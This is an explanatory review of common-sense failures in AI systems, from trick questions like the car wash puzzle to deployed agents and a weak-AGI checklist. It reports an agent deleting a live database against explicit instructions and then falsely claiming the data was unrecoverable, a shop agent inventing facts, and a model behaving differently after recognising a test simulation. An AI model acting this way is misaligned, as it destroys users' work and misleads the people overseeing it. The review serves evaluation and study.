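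Six of the seven models favoured walking in every wording of the car wash question. Across all three errands, those six got 9 of 108 prompts right. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving in 16 of its 18 prompts and averaged −2.4 on the car wash, or odds of eleven to one for driving.

When the researchers masked the distance, every model moved towards driving. Changing the purpose of the trip generally had less effect, and sometimes moved models in the wrong direction. The size of the difference depended heavily on what the researchers put in place of the masked words, so they treat this as rough evidence.

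Their better evidence comes from varying the distance to the car wash. They tried 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that treated the car as essential would favour driving to the car wash at every distance. The six failing models instead favoured walking when the car wash was near. This preference weakened gradually with distance, much as it did for the coffee shop, and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

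The purpose of the trip did make a difference. At 10 metres, Qwen3.5-27B scored +6.1 for coffee (odds of about 450 to one in favour of walking) and +2.4 for the car wash (about eleven to one). Changing the purpose from coffee to a car wash cut the odds of walking about fortyfold, but walking was still well ahead. So the model had some information about what a car wash requires, but that requirement counted as only one consideration among others when it should have decided the answer.

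GPT-OSS-120B showed the same gradual pattern. It got the car wash right because it had only a weak preference for walking, scoring +0.9 even for coffee 10 metres away. Its success did not carry over to other tests. It was right in only one of Opper's ten runs. In a broader test by Li and colleagues, where models wrote their answers freely, it was right 32 per cent of the time when some object had to be at the destination.

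This method measures a model's immediate preference, before it writes out any reasoning. It is a precise way to study how the short distance affects the answer, but it is harsh on a product that normally reasons before answering.

### Taking the requirement away

GPT-OSS-120B's result points to a weakness in the car wash question. A model can answer "drive" without considering the car at all, perhaps because it treats driving as the safe choice. Asking whether to walk or drive to the car wash *to buy a gift card* tests for this. A model that took account of the car in the original question should now switch to "walk", while one that favours driving regardless will still answer "drive".

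Li and colleagues built 100 such pairs, in which a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removes the requirement and reverses the sensible choice. Five people rated every version, and at least four had to agree on the answer. Ten models answered each version seven times. The researchers measured *selectivity*, which is the rate at which a model chose the more demanding action when it was necessary minus the rate when it was unnecessary. A model that always drives scores 100 − 100 = 0, and a perfect model scores 100.

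The last column of this table covers the 16 scenarios of the car-wash type, where something has to be present at the destination:

| | Demanding action chosen when necessary | When unnecessary | Selectivity | Correct when something must be present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 87.6 | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 82.6 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 81.6 | 100% |
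| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 61.0 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 41.0 | 28% |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 86.7 | not reported |

Claude Opus 4.6 would rank first in an ordinary test, with a perfect score when the requirement applied. But it also chose the demanding action in 18 per cent of the cases that didn't call for it, so it ranked fourth of the ten models on selectivity. All ten applied an absent requirement more often than they missed one that was present. Applying an absent requirement is also a failure of common sense, though a less embarrassing one, and a test made only of trick questions cannot detect it.

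The human raters did far better than Rapidata's 10,000 people, but they had training, earned $35 an hour and answered different questions. Their score is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept only scenarios on which the raters agreed. Even so, their score suggests that haste and the strangeness of the car wash question explain a good part of the 28.5 per cent who chose "walk".

Marking also needs care. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 mark some of the answers and told it what each scenario was meant to test, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in the versions *without* the requirement. It made no mistakes when given only the question, the correct answer and the response.

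### Changing only the numbers

An older puzzle shows how much can depend on details that shouldn't matter. The solver is told how many brothers and sisters Alice has and must work out how many sisters one of her brothers has. If Alice has *M* sisters, each brother has *M* + 1, because Alice is his sister too. For example, if she has three brothers and six sisters, each brother has seven sisters.

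The first report on the puzzle, *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), was subtitled "Simple Tasks Showing Complete Reasoning Breakdown in State-Of-the-Art Large Language Models". The journal version, by Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), is titled *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*. The newer title describes the results better, because although many models got almost nothing right, the better ones succeeded or failed depending on the numbers in the puzzle. The researchers made four versions with different small numbers and ran each at least 30 times for every model and style of instruction. GPT-4 was right about 48 per cent of the time overall, but almost every time on one version and almost never on another.

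Luck is very unlikely to explain that pattern. At 95 per cent confidence, the Wilson formula puts a model's true rate of correct answers below about 11 per cent if it got none right in 30 runs, and above about 89 per cent if it got all 30 right. A tester who repeated only one version, whichever it was, would therefore have got a precise but misleading result.

To narrow down the cause, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the puzzle's opening sentence but asked instead how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. Models that failed the original puzzle did well on these control questions, so they could read the numbers, add them and count Alice as a girl. The researchers conclude that the models failed to recognise the same problem when its numbers changed.

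Models that write out long reasoning before they answer did better, but their results were still uneven. DeepSeek-R1 solved about 80 per cent of the problems from a demanding 2024 school mathematics competition but scored only 59 per cent on a version of the puzzle about male and female friends. The scores of OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied much less from one version to another, although the researchers could not rule out that these models had seen similar puzzles in training. All of these models are now well over a year old, so the scores are less useful now than the method, though the researchers acknowledge that their variations were not very diverse.

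### Does the model have the knowledge?

A tester can also look for the missing knowledge directly. Jo, an independent researcher, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times with the distance set at 100 metres, and the model recommended walking every time. When Jo then asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", the model corrected itself in 95 per cent of cases. This follow-up question nearly gives away the answer, but a model that knew nothing about car washes could not have used the hint.

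Jo also changed the *system prompt*, the instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's question. When the prompt included facts about the user, such as that the car was parked in the driveway at home, the model was right in 6 of 20 runs. When the prompt included a four-step template called STAR, which asked the model to describe the Situation, Task, Action and Result, it was right in 17 of 20. Jo credits the "Task" step. In all 17 correct answers, the model described the task as something to do with the car, and in the three wrong ones it described the task as getting the person there.

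The template worked far less well inside a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo tried the template on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right in all 100 runs. Jo then put the same template inside the prompt for InterviewMate, an interview-coaching product. That prompt had grown to more than 60 lines, and the model was right in none of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

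The longer prompt also told the model to "lead with specifics", and Jo thinks this made it commit to an answer before reasoning. One reply began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the template, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. This explanation is plausible, but Jo did not test it by removing the instruction or moving the template. Jo also did not run Sonnet 4.6 without the template, so the newer model alone may account for some of the improvement from 85 to 100 per cent. The finding is still clear enough to matter to anyone who tests a bare model and then builds a product around it.

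Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, looked for the same failure on a larger scale. They call it *salience bias*: eye-catching details such as numbers lead a model to start calculating and overlook something that makes the task impossible. Their 1,145 items include carrying water in a slotted spoon, lighting a lighter 50 metres under water, and buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. To pass, a model had to point out the problem and decline to produce a plan.

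Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, passing 54.8 per cent of the items. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5 per cent, and eight models passed fewer than 30 per cent. Models failed more often on items that contained more irrelevant numbers.

These rates don't show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because the researchers rewrote and selected items that a strong model had failed. They also collected no data from people, so nobody knows how many would make the same mistakes.

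In many of the failures, the model identified the problem and went ahead anyway. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did this on 44 per cent of all items. When Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the task, more than 90 per cent of the answers were correct. They conclude that the models have the knowledge but the framing of the task suppresses it. This conclusion is sound for these cases but less secure for the other failures, because they re-asked only about problems the models had already identified.

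Such results don't show that the models have common sense, if common sense includes the ability to apply what one knows. A person who can explain why a car must be at the car wash to be cleaned, but regularly walks there without it, has a problem that more knowledge won't solve.

### Weighing the explanations

The evidence is strongest for the influence of surface cues on models' answers. Moving the car wash farther away changed the preferred answer although the correct one stayed the same, and Li and colleagues found a similar effect in models that wrote their own answers. Across 19 scenarios, accuracy was 70 per cent when the cue was strong, 76 per cent when it was medium and 84 per cent when it was weak.

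The requirement is also unstated, and some models do better when the question states it. Adding a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" improved Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 points more than adding an irrelevant clause did, though most of the stronger models gained little. But missing information cannot be the whole explanation. Jo's model usually failed even when the prompt included the car's location, and the sibling puzzle states almost everything a reader needs.

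A third explanation comes from pragmatics, the study of how people work out what a speaker means. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the researcher Marina Danilevsky describes such puzzles as tests of whether a model can judge the user's intent, and suggests that a deliberately unclear question deserves little better than a wrong answer. This is a fair defence of the people who chose "walk", but a weaker one of the models, whose stated reasons were mostly about short distances, fuel and the environment and showed no sign that they had considered another meaning. The models also missed requirements in the paired scenarios, where at least four of five people had agreed on the answer.

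Chris Hay, also of IBM, blames too little reasoning and says the models that fail are typically small or have "thinking" switched off. Some of Opper's results support him, since the reasoning version of Grok-4-1 was right eight times out of ten and the non-reasoning version was never right. But Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older and lighter model, was right every time. A gift-card question would show whether Flash Lite tends to answer "drive" whatever the question. Li and colleagues found that telling four models to think step by step barely changed their selectivity. Varying how much reasoning each model could do would test Hay's explanation properly, but they did not do this.

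Claimed fixes for the problem need the same scrutiny. Wu and colleagues found that a single instruction to check first whether a task was feasible helped models avoid many more traps. But every item in their test was a trap, so an instruction that made models suspicious of everything would also have raised their scores. Li and colleagues used their pairs to test three instructions on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved scores, by about 4 points.

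### When a question becomes famous

The car wash question is now a poor test of new models. Danilevsky says it no longer works because it is on Reddit and has "been learned". She offers no measurements, but the sibling puzzle shows how this can happen.

Nezhurina and colleagues published the puzzle in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the following month, solved nearly every version of it, including one with Bob in place of Alice. It then did very badly on a similar puzzle featuring both Alice and Bob, which the researchers had not yet released. They suspected that Claude's training data had included the original puzzle, so they tried to reproduce the effect by training Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on examples of it. Llama's score rose from almost zero to almost perfect on most versions of the original, but it still did poorly on the similar puzzle. The researchers cannot prove that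 Claude had seen the original, but they showed that a model can learn one puzzle without learning to solve others like it.

The newest results on car-wash-type questions come from July 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every paired scenario correctly when something had to be present, while GPT-5.4 got fewer than half right. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the ten models chose driving only 46 per cent of the time on average. None of these studies includes GPT-6 Astra or the other models released in September 2026. Unverified SimpleBench scores suggest that the newest models handle trick questions about as well as a small group of adults, but these scores can't replace tests on fresh pairs.

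A new pair of questions needs a different object and a different detail that makes the wrong answer tempting. For example, someone needs a passport photo of their son, has a photo booth round the corner, and asks whether to go now or wait until he is home from school. The matching question offers the same choice, but they need only an envelope for the photo, from a shop round the corner. Because this pair is now published, a tester should write a new one and run both questions many times.

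## Common-sense failures in systems people use

A chatbot that recommends walking to a car wash does little harm, because the user can ignore it. But businesses now let similar models order stock and edit databases, and driverless taxis carry passengers. An absurd mistake by one of these products can have several causes besides the lack of common sense that people often blame, and each cause needs a different fix.

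### A test for failures in use

A mistake is a common-sense failure if an ordinary adult with the same information and instructions would have known better and none of the causes below explains the mistake.

- *Missing information*: the system could not see or look up a fact it needed, such as a customer's new address.
- *Bad instructions*: a sensible adult who followed them would have made the same mistake.
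- *Invented facts*: the system stated something it had no grounds for, such as a made-up phone number. An adult would avoid this too, but only by having no number to give, and the fix is to check statements against a record.
- *Excessive permissions*: the system could do something that nobody in its position should be able to do unsupervised. This explains the damage more than the mistake, so it often accompanies another cause.

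"The same information" means what the system had available at the time. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a rule it wrote weeks ago may be unavailable unless it can find the rule in its notes. For skilled work, the comparison should be with an adult who has the skill, such as a licensed driver.

Hindsight makes almost any mistake look obvious. A careful investigator would therefore show several adults only the record up to the moment of the mistake and ask what they would do. Li and colleagues required four of five people to agree on the answer to each of their paired questions, which would be a reasonable standard here too. Few incidents leave a record detailed enough for this test, so the verdicts below are judgments based on published accounts.

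### A shop run by a model

Anthropic's *Project Vend* is one of the fullest first-hand records of such failures. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop from a fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, which everyone called Claudius, had instructions to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices, talk to customers on the messaging service Slack, and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shop and secretly played the wholesaler.

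Claudius was good at finding suppliers, and it refused requests for dangerous items. But the shop lost money, most steeply after a customer jokingly asked for a tungsten cube. Other customers wanted metal cubes too, so Claudius bought many and sold them for less than it paid.

| What Claudius did | Would an ordinary shopkeeper have known better? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Kept selling Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where it was free, after a customer pointed this out | Yes | Common sense |
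| Let an offer of $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, go by | Yes | Common sense |
| Quoted prices for metal cubes without researching them | Yes | Common sense, made worse by poor tools |
| Told customers to pay into an account that did not exist | Yes, by checking the account | Invented fact |
| Gave Anthropic staff 25 per cent off when nearly all its customers were Anthropic staff | Yes | Common sense, perhaps made worse by training to be helpful |

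The staff discount is the most revealing of these mistakes. When an employee questioned it, Claudius said the employee had made an excellent point and eventually announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It could evidently follow the argument but didn't stick to the conclusion, much like the models that notice the catch in a trick question and still answer wrongly. Poor memory may also have contributed, since Anthropic lists learning and memory among the shop's main problems.

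On 31 March Claudius invented a conversation with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked, and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. These are invented facts, but the promise is also a failure of common sense, because any adult would know that a computer program can't wear clothes. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode, but notes that the set-up was somewhat deceptive, because Claudius had been told it was using email when it was using Slack.

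In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It also had better tools, including customer records and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. Before answering a request for a new product, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. The changes overlapped, and customers were also tiring of haggling, so it is hard to say how much each change helped.

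A less successful fix was to give Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so it was a poor check on Claudius's judgment.

Some of the remaining mistakes were not failures of common sense. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals, which few ordinary adults would have known. But asking which items shoplifters had taken, in order to message them and demand payment, was a failure of common sense, because nobody knew who the shoplifters were.

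Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses to run. Its San Francisco shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 under an agent called Luna, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Luna hired two people but failed to schedule anyone for opening day, then persuaded one of them to come in at the last minute. Any shop manager would know to schedule staff for opening day.

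Luna's best-known decision is harder to fault. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after forgetting its own policy and needing a reminder. Many human managers would also have fired the worker, and the forgetting looks like a memory problem. The more important safeguard concerns permissions. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the workers' pay, so nobody's livelihood depends only on an AI's judgment.

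According to Andon Labs' account, quoted in Willison (2026), an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for the company's café in Stockholm, which had no stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, but they said the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly. Mona may not have known that there was no stove, and some adults might not know that eggs can explode in a high-speed oven. But almost any adult would have known that canned tomatoes are unsuitable for fresh sandwiches.

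### Ordering at the drive-through

By August 2025, the fast-food chain Taco Bell had put automated voice ordering into more than 500 American drive-throughs. In one widely shared clip, a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water, which seemed to crash the system. In another, the system kept asking a man who had ordered a large Mountain Dew what he wanted to drink with it.

The second clip shows the clearer failure. The system had all the information it needed, and any adult would know that a Mountain Dew is a drink. A script probably required the system to ask about drinks, but an employee with the same script would have skipped the question. The order for 18,000 cups is more ambiguous. An employee would have laughed or called a manager, so if the system was designed to hand implausible orders to a person, it behaved sensibly. If it crashed, the fault was closer to an ordinary software bug.

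Dane Mathews, Taco Bell's digital and technology chief, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company was reconsidering where to use the system, and that people might handle orders better at busy restaurants. A quantity limit would be a simple fix for absurd orders, but it would not solve the Mountain Dew problem, which requires the software to connect what the customer has already said with the purpose of its next question.

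### School buses and dead traffic lights

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo taxi driving around a stopped school bus. Waymo said the bus had partly blocked the driveway the car was leaving, and that the car could not see the lights or the sign. If so, the car lacked information, but a careful driver might have waited just on seeing the stopped bus.

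That explanation does not cover the events in Austin, Texas, where the school district counted about 20 illegal passes by Waymo cars in the first months of the school year. Waymo identified a software problem, and in December it recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles. The district said some violations had happened after an update meant to prevent them. Any licensed driver would have known the rule, so the cars fail the test wherever they could detect the signals. "Common sense" is a slightly odd name for this fault, because drivers learn the rule from a handbook. Common sense comes in when a driver understands why the rule exists and so knows to wait even when the scene looks unusual.

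The power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 caused a different failure. Many traffic lights went dark, Waymo cars stopped in the streets and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service. Waymo explained that its cars are designed to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. So many cars sent requests at once that the replies were slow to arrive.

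The failure came largely from the cars' instructions. One driver who stops at a dark junction to phone a supervisor causes a short delay, but a whole fleet doing so can block a city. A human driver would soon have seen that the whole district was dark and stopped calling. Waymo fixed this by telling the cars about regional power cuts, so that they could proceed more decisively.

### Deleted data

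In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He had told it to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him he could not recover the data. He tried anyway and succeeded.

This incident had at least three causes. An adult told to change nothing would have known not to delete a database, so the agent fails the common-sense test. It also made up its statement about recovery. Finally, it should never have been able to delete live data while working on a test version. The agent said it had "panicked", but this is poor evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible confession as easily as any other text.

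Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating test databases from live ones automatically and promised a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss changes without making them. An employer would take similar precautions with a new programmer. These measures greatly reduce the damage the agent's bad judgment can do, but they don't improve its judgment.

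In the same month a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, lost files to Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent. By his reconstruction, the agent tried to create a folder, did not notice that the attempt had failed, and moved his files one by one to the nonexistent folder, so that each one overwrote the last. A person moving papers into a new filing cabinet would notice if the cabinet was missing. The fix is to make the agent check the result of each step before taking the next, much like the compulsory checks that helped Claudius.

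### From anecdotes to rates

All these cases became public because someone found them remarkable, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. Three absurd orders would be alarming if a shop had placed 30 orders, but much less so if it had placed 3,000. Taco Bell said its system had handled two million orders, but dividing two famous clips by two million would understate how often it fails, because most people don't film a wrong order. Calculating a failure rate requires a complete count of failures of a defined kind and the number of chances to fail. Waymo did give the number of chances for the power cut. Its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, so they coped with many of them.

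A system's failure rate also needs to be compared with people's. An association of state school-transport directors estimates that American drivers illegally pass stopped school buses tens of millions of times a year. These drivers know the rule and break it anyway, so an ordinary adult might not always have done better than a driverless car. A fair comparison would measure how often people and driverless cars each pass a stopped bus when they encounter one.

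Waymo's researchers compared crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury, and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians. The researchers work for the company, the human figures depend on adjustments for unreported crashes, and the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. These problems are unlikely to explain all of the differences, because the differences are so large.

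The distance was too short to show much about deaths. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would on average have caused fewer than one death over the same distance.

A low crash rate is good evidence that the cars are safe, even if a few videos make them look dangerous. It is weaker evidence that they have common sense, because it leaves out failures that do not cause a crash, such as stopping at a dark junction and blocking an ambulance.

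### Counting errors in freelance work

Office and freelance work is harder to score, but *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) counted both successes and kinds of error. It used 240 projects that professionals had already completed, including animations, floor plans and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Six AI agents received the original briefs and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept each result as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects, or about six.

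The researchers also sorted the evaluators' comments from roughly 400 evaluations into four kinds of fault. A piece of work could have more than one kind, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Fault | Share of work affected | Example | Could an ordinary adult have spotted it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Child-like drawings made of simple shapes | Often, but fixing it takes skill |
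| Incomplete | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds where the client wanted 8 minutes | Usually |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file | Yes, by opening it |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that changes its appearance between views | Yes, by comparing the views |

More than half of the work had a fault that a client could probably have found just by opening the files. The last three rows of the table list faults that needed little expertise to notice, and between 54.4 and 68.1 per cent of the work had at least one of them. The lower figure follows because Mazeika and colleagues assigned at least one fault to each piece of work, and only 45.6 per cent had poor quality. The upper figure is the sum of the last three rows.

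This is an upper estimate of common-sense failures, because some agents worked through a text-only command line and may have lacked information, such as what their own videos looked like. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents being unable to check and correct their work in this way. But an adult who couldn't open a file would at least have warned the client.

These agents are now a year old, and newer ones do much better. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, by mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 per cent of the projects, over six times the first record. Part of the rise came from a better harness, which let agents use more than 30 professional programs and spend up to 24 hours on each project. Because agents tended to be too optimistic about their own output, the centre also added a second agent, which criticised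 the work until it approved the result or the money ran out.

The update has no new breakdown of errors, so it doesn't show whether careless errors fell faster than the rest. One example suggests that some remain. When asked for a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a good-looking one. The picture did not show the crude 3D model GPT-5.5 had made, so it would have misled a client who built from it.

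The centre also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. It ranked the models in nearly the right order but gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9 per cent, compared with 6.3 per cent from the human evaluators. A company that uses another model to count its product's failures should have people check a sample, because both models may overlook the same things.

### Mollick's tests of Claude Fable 5.2

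The strongest case that simple failures are disappearing comes from Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who regularly tests new models. In April 2025 he called the best models "Jagged AGI" because they were superhuman in some areas but so unreliable that it often took human expertise to know where they worked (quoted in Willison, 2025). In November 2026 he tested Claude Fable 5.2 for his newsletter, One Useful Thing, and called it "almost" AGI. His standard was an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He found that the remaining gaps no longer involved simple errors or invented facts.

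Mollick gave Fable several large jobs, each with a short prompt:

- *A games console.* Fable worked out how to control a small keyboard that had no public instructions he knew of, and wrote six games for it on the first try.
- *A business.* It compared 22 ideas and designed a service that would tell equipment sellers about public building projects before bidding opened, using records from 201 local governments. It asked before sending requests to officials. Mollick would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of MBA students, but he stopped before finding out whether Fable could run the business.
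- *A literature course.* It rebuilt a notoriously hard course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick and other AI systems found no major errors.
- *A research paper.* It estimated that new company registrations in Colorado rose by about 17 per cent when the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1.

Mollick asked for a fun and engaging version of the course, and Fable first produced fifteen weeks of joyless web pages with tests. When he told it to make something beautiful, it produced a children's game with bells to ring. The paper was 182 pages long because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Fable could fix the problems with the course in minutes once Mollick pointed them out, but it had not noticed them itself.

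Mollick describes the course's problems as lapses of taste and judgment, and the uncut paper shows a lack of restraint. Whether these are failures of common sense depends on how widely ordinary adults would agree about them. Almost anyone asked for a fun course would know that a long series of tests isn't one, so that lapse counts. The 182-page paper probably counts too, at least if the comparison is with people who read research papers, because they know that readers have limited time.

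Other lapses are not failures of common sense. When Fable explained why a poem's rhythm mattered, it ignored what Auden himself had written about the poem, but noticing that omission takes some scholarship. If half of a group of sensible adults liked the game with the bells, the rest could call it tasteless but not a failure of common sense.

Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* distinguishes "objective" intelligence, which solves problems with clear answers, from "subjective" intelligence, which deals with vague problems such as how to live well. Engineers can train and check only the objective kind, according to the essay. It claims that AI has no subjective intelligence, and that this gap is as large as it was in 2022.

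This distinction is useful, but the claim that nobody can check subjective judgment goes too far, because people agree about quality often enough to score a good part of it. When evaluators for the freelance index compared two agents' work, pairs of them reached the same verdict (one better, the other better, or a tie) 56.9 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed. They chose opposite winners in only 5.9 per cent of cases.

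A more formal exercise gives some support to Mollick's finding. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's report on tests in which teams of scientists used the same underlying model. The report describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research of only shallow relevance and overrating the novelty of small variations. These are lapses by an expert's standard, but an ordinary adult would have missed them too.

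Mollick's own tests show that Fable can do large jobs without obvious blunders, which would have been surprising in 2025, but they can't show how rare blunders have become. He had early access, chose the tasks himself, and reports a handful of impressive projects without a success rate. He also admits that nobody has fully checked the paper's results.

### How far laboratory questions predict failures in use

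A good score on common-sense questions is a poor guide to how well a product will perform at work. Claude Fable 5 came within two points of the human baseline on SimpleBench but completed fewer than one in six of the freelance projects. Much of the difference comes from professional skill, which SimpleBench doesn't test, so a buyer who saw only the SimpleBench score would expect too much.

Questions also help the system by making it clear that there is something to decide. If someone had asked Mona whether canned tomatoes belong in a fresh sandwich, it would probably have said no. At the café nobody asked, and the agent had to notice the problem while solving another. A product may also have a long list of instructions, weeks of history, and customers who keep pushing for a discount. Jo's experiment with the interview-coaching prompt suggests that the instructions alone can make a large difference.

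Longer work tests narrow the gap but don't close it. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three of them, including the freelance index, for the research organisation Epoch AI. They expect progress on these tests to correlate with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not show that a system could do a whole job. The freelance index, for example, leaves out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team.

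Simulations can mislead in the other direction. Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation of the vending business. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, quotes Fable 5.2's disappointing results on it. The model recognised that it was in a simulation and treated supplier failures and customer complaints as traps. It placed small orders without bulk discounts and paid 40 per cent more for items. Some commentators replied that its suspicion was correct, since it was in a test. The same caution in a real shop would be a failure of common sense, but the simulation can't show whether Fable would behave that way there.

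Laboratory questions are therefore better for finding kinds of failure than for predicting how often they occur. If a model often ignores an unstated requirement in paired questions, a company that wants to use it for deliveries should check its own records for that mistake. To estimate the rate, the company could let the product propose decisions while people still make them, take a random sample of 1,000, and have several adults judge each one without knowing whether a person or the product proposed it. Even if they found no failures, the true rate could be as high as about 4 in 1,000, by the Wilson formula. That rate might be acceptable for sandwich orders, but probably not for deleting databases.

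## Combining many tests into one verdict

Conversations, question sets, paired questions and checks on a working product usually give conflicting results, and two reasonable rules for combining those results can lead to opposite verdicts on the same scores. Researchers and forecasters have tried a checklist, a weighted score, a profile with no total, and a count of hard tasks.

### A checklist

Anthony (2020), a user of the forecasting website Metaculus, wrote the best-known checklist for the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. According to the site's earlier page for it, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a single system must do four things that a typical college-educated person can easily do:

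- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award in a contest for chatbots;
- score at least 90 per cent on a robust set of Winograd-type questions, such as WinoGrande;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students (600 points in 2016) on the full mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, using only images of the exam pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
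- learn the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

A later wording drops the limit on SAT exams, which nobody could have checked for a model whose developer keeps its training data private.

Metaculus will accept either a public demonstration or a credible statement by the developers that their system can do all four. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote. A company could therefore settle the question with a credible announcement if nobody contested it.

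| Criterion | Best evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | GPT-4.5 won 73% of five-minute games, and GPT-5 won 59% of 15-minute games | Arguable |
| Winograd-type questions | UNICORN scored about 91% on WinoGrande in 2021 | Yes |
| SAT mathematics | GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in OpenAI's own tests in 2023, around the 89th percentile | Very probably |
| Atari game | Specialist programs have explored all 24 rooms, but typically not within the time limit | Not shown |

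The Turing test result is arguable because Metaculus's administrators expect well-informed judges who try to catch the machine, but most of the San Diego judges made small talk. The SAT result is not quite conclusive either, because OpenAI gave GPT-4 the questions as text and added images only where a question needed one.

gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI* reports that Ethan Mollick counts the Atari game as the only item left. That is fair if one accepts the San Diego experiments as the required Turing test. The article also credits GPT-3 with the Winograd item, but GPT-3 fell just short of the mark on the original schemas.

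The game is hard because a player who explores at random almost never scores and so gets little guidance. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), GPT-4o correctly identified the need to fetch a key but consistently failed to do so. GPT-4o is long out of date, and specialist programs do much better. In *TopoExplore* (2026), a program called Go-Explore reached all 24 rooms in 62 per cent of 50 runs, and the median successful run took 42 million frames. If that figure counts every frame of the game, the run lasted about 194 hours at 60 frames a second, nearly twice the 100-hour limit.

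Finishing the first level would not be enough. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) explains that a player has to collect three of the level's four keys and save two until near the end, but can do this after visiting only 15 of the 24 rooms.

The single-system requirement is another obstacle, because no one system produced all the evidence in the table. The system must be integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe its progress during the Atari game. One bettor in the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet No because of this rule and the Atari game.

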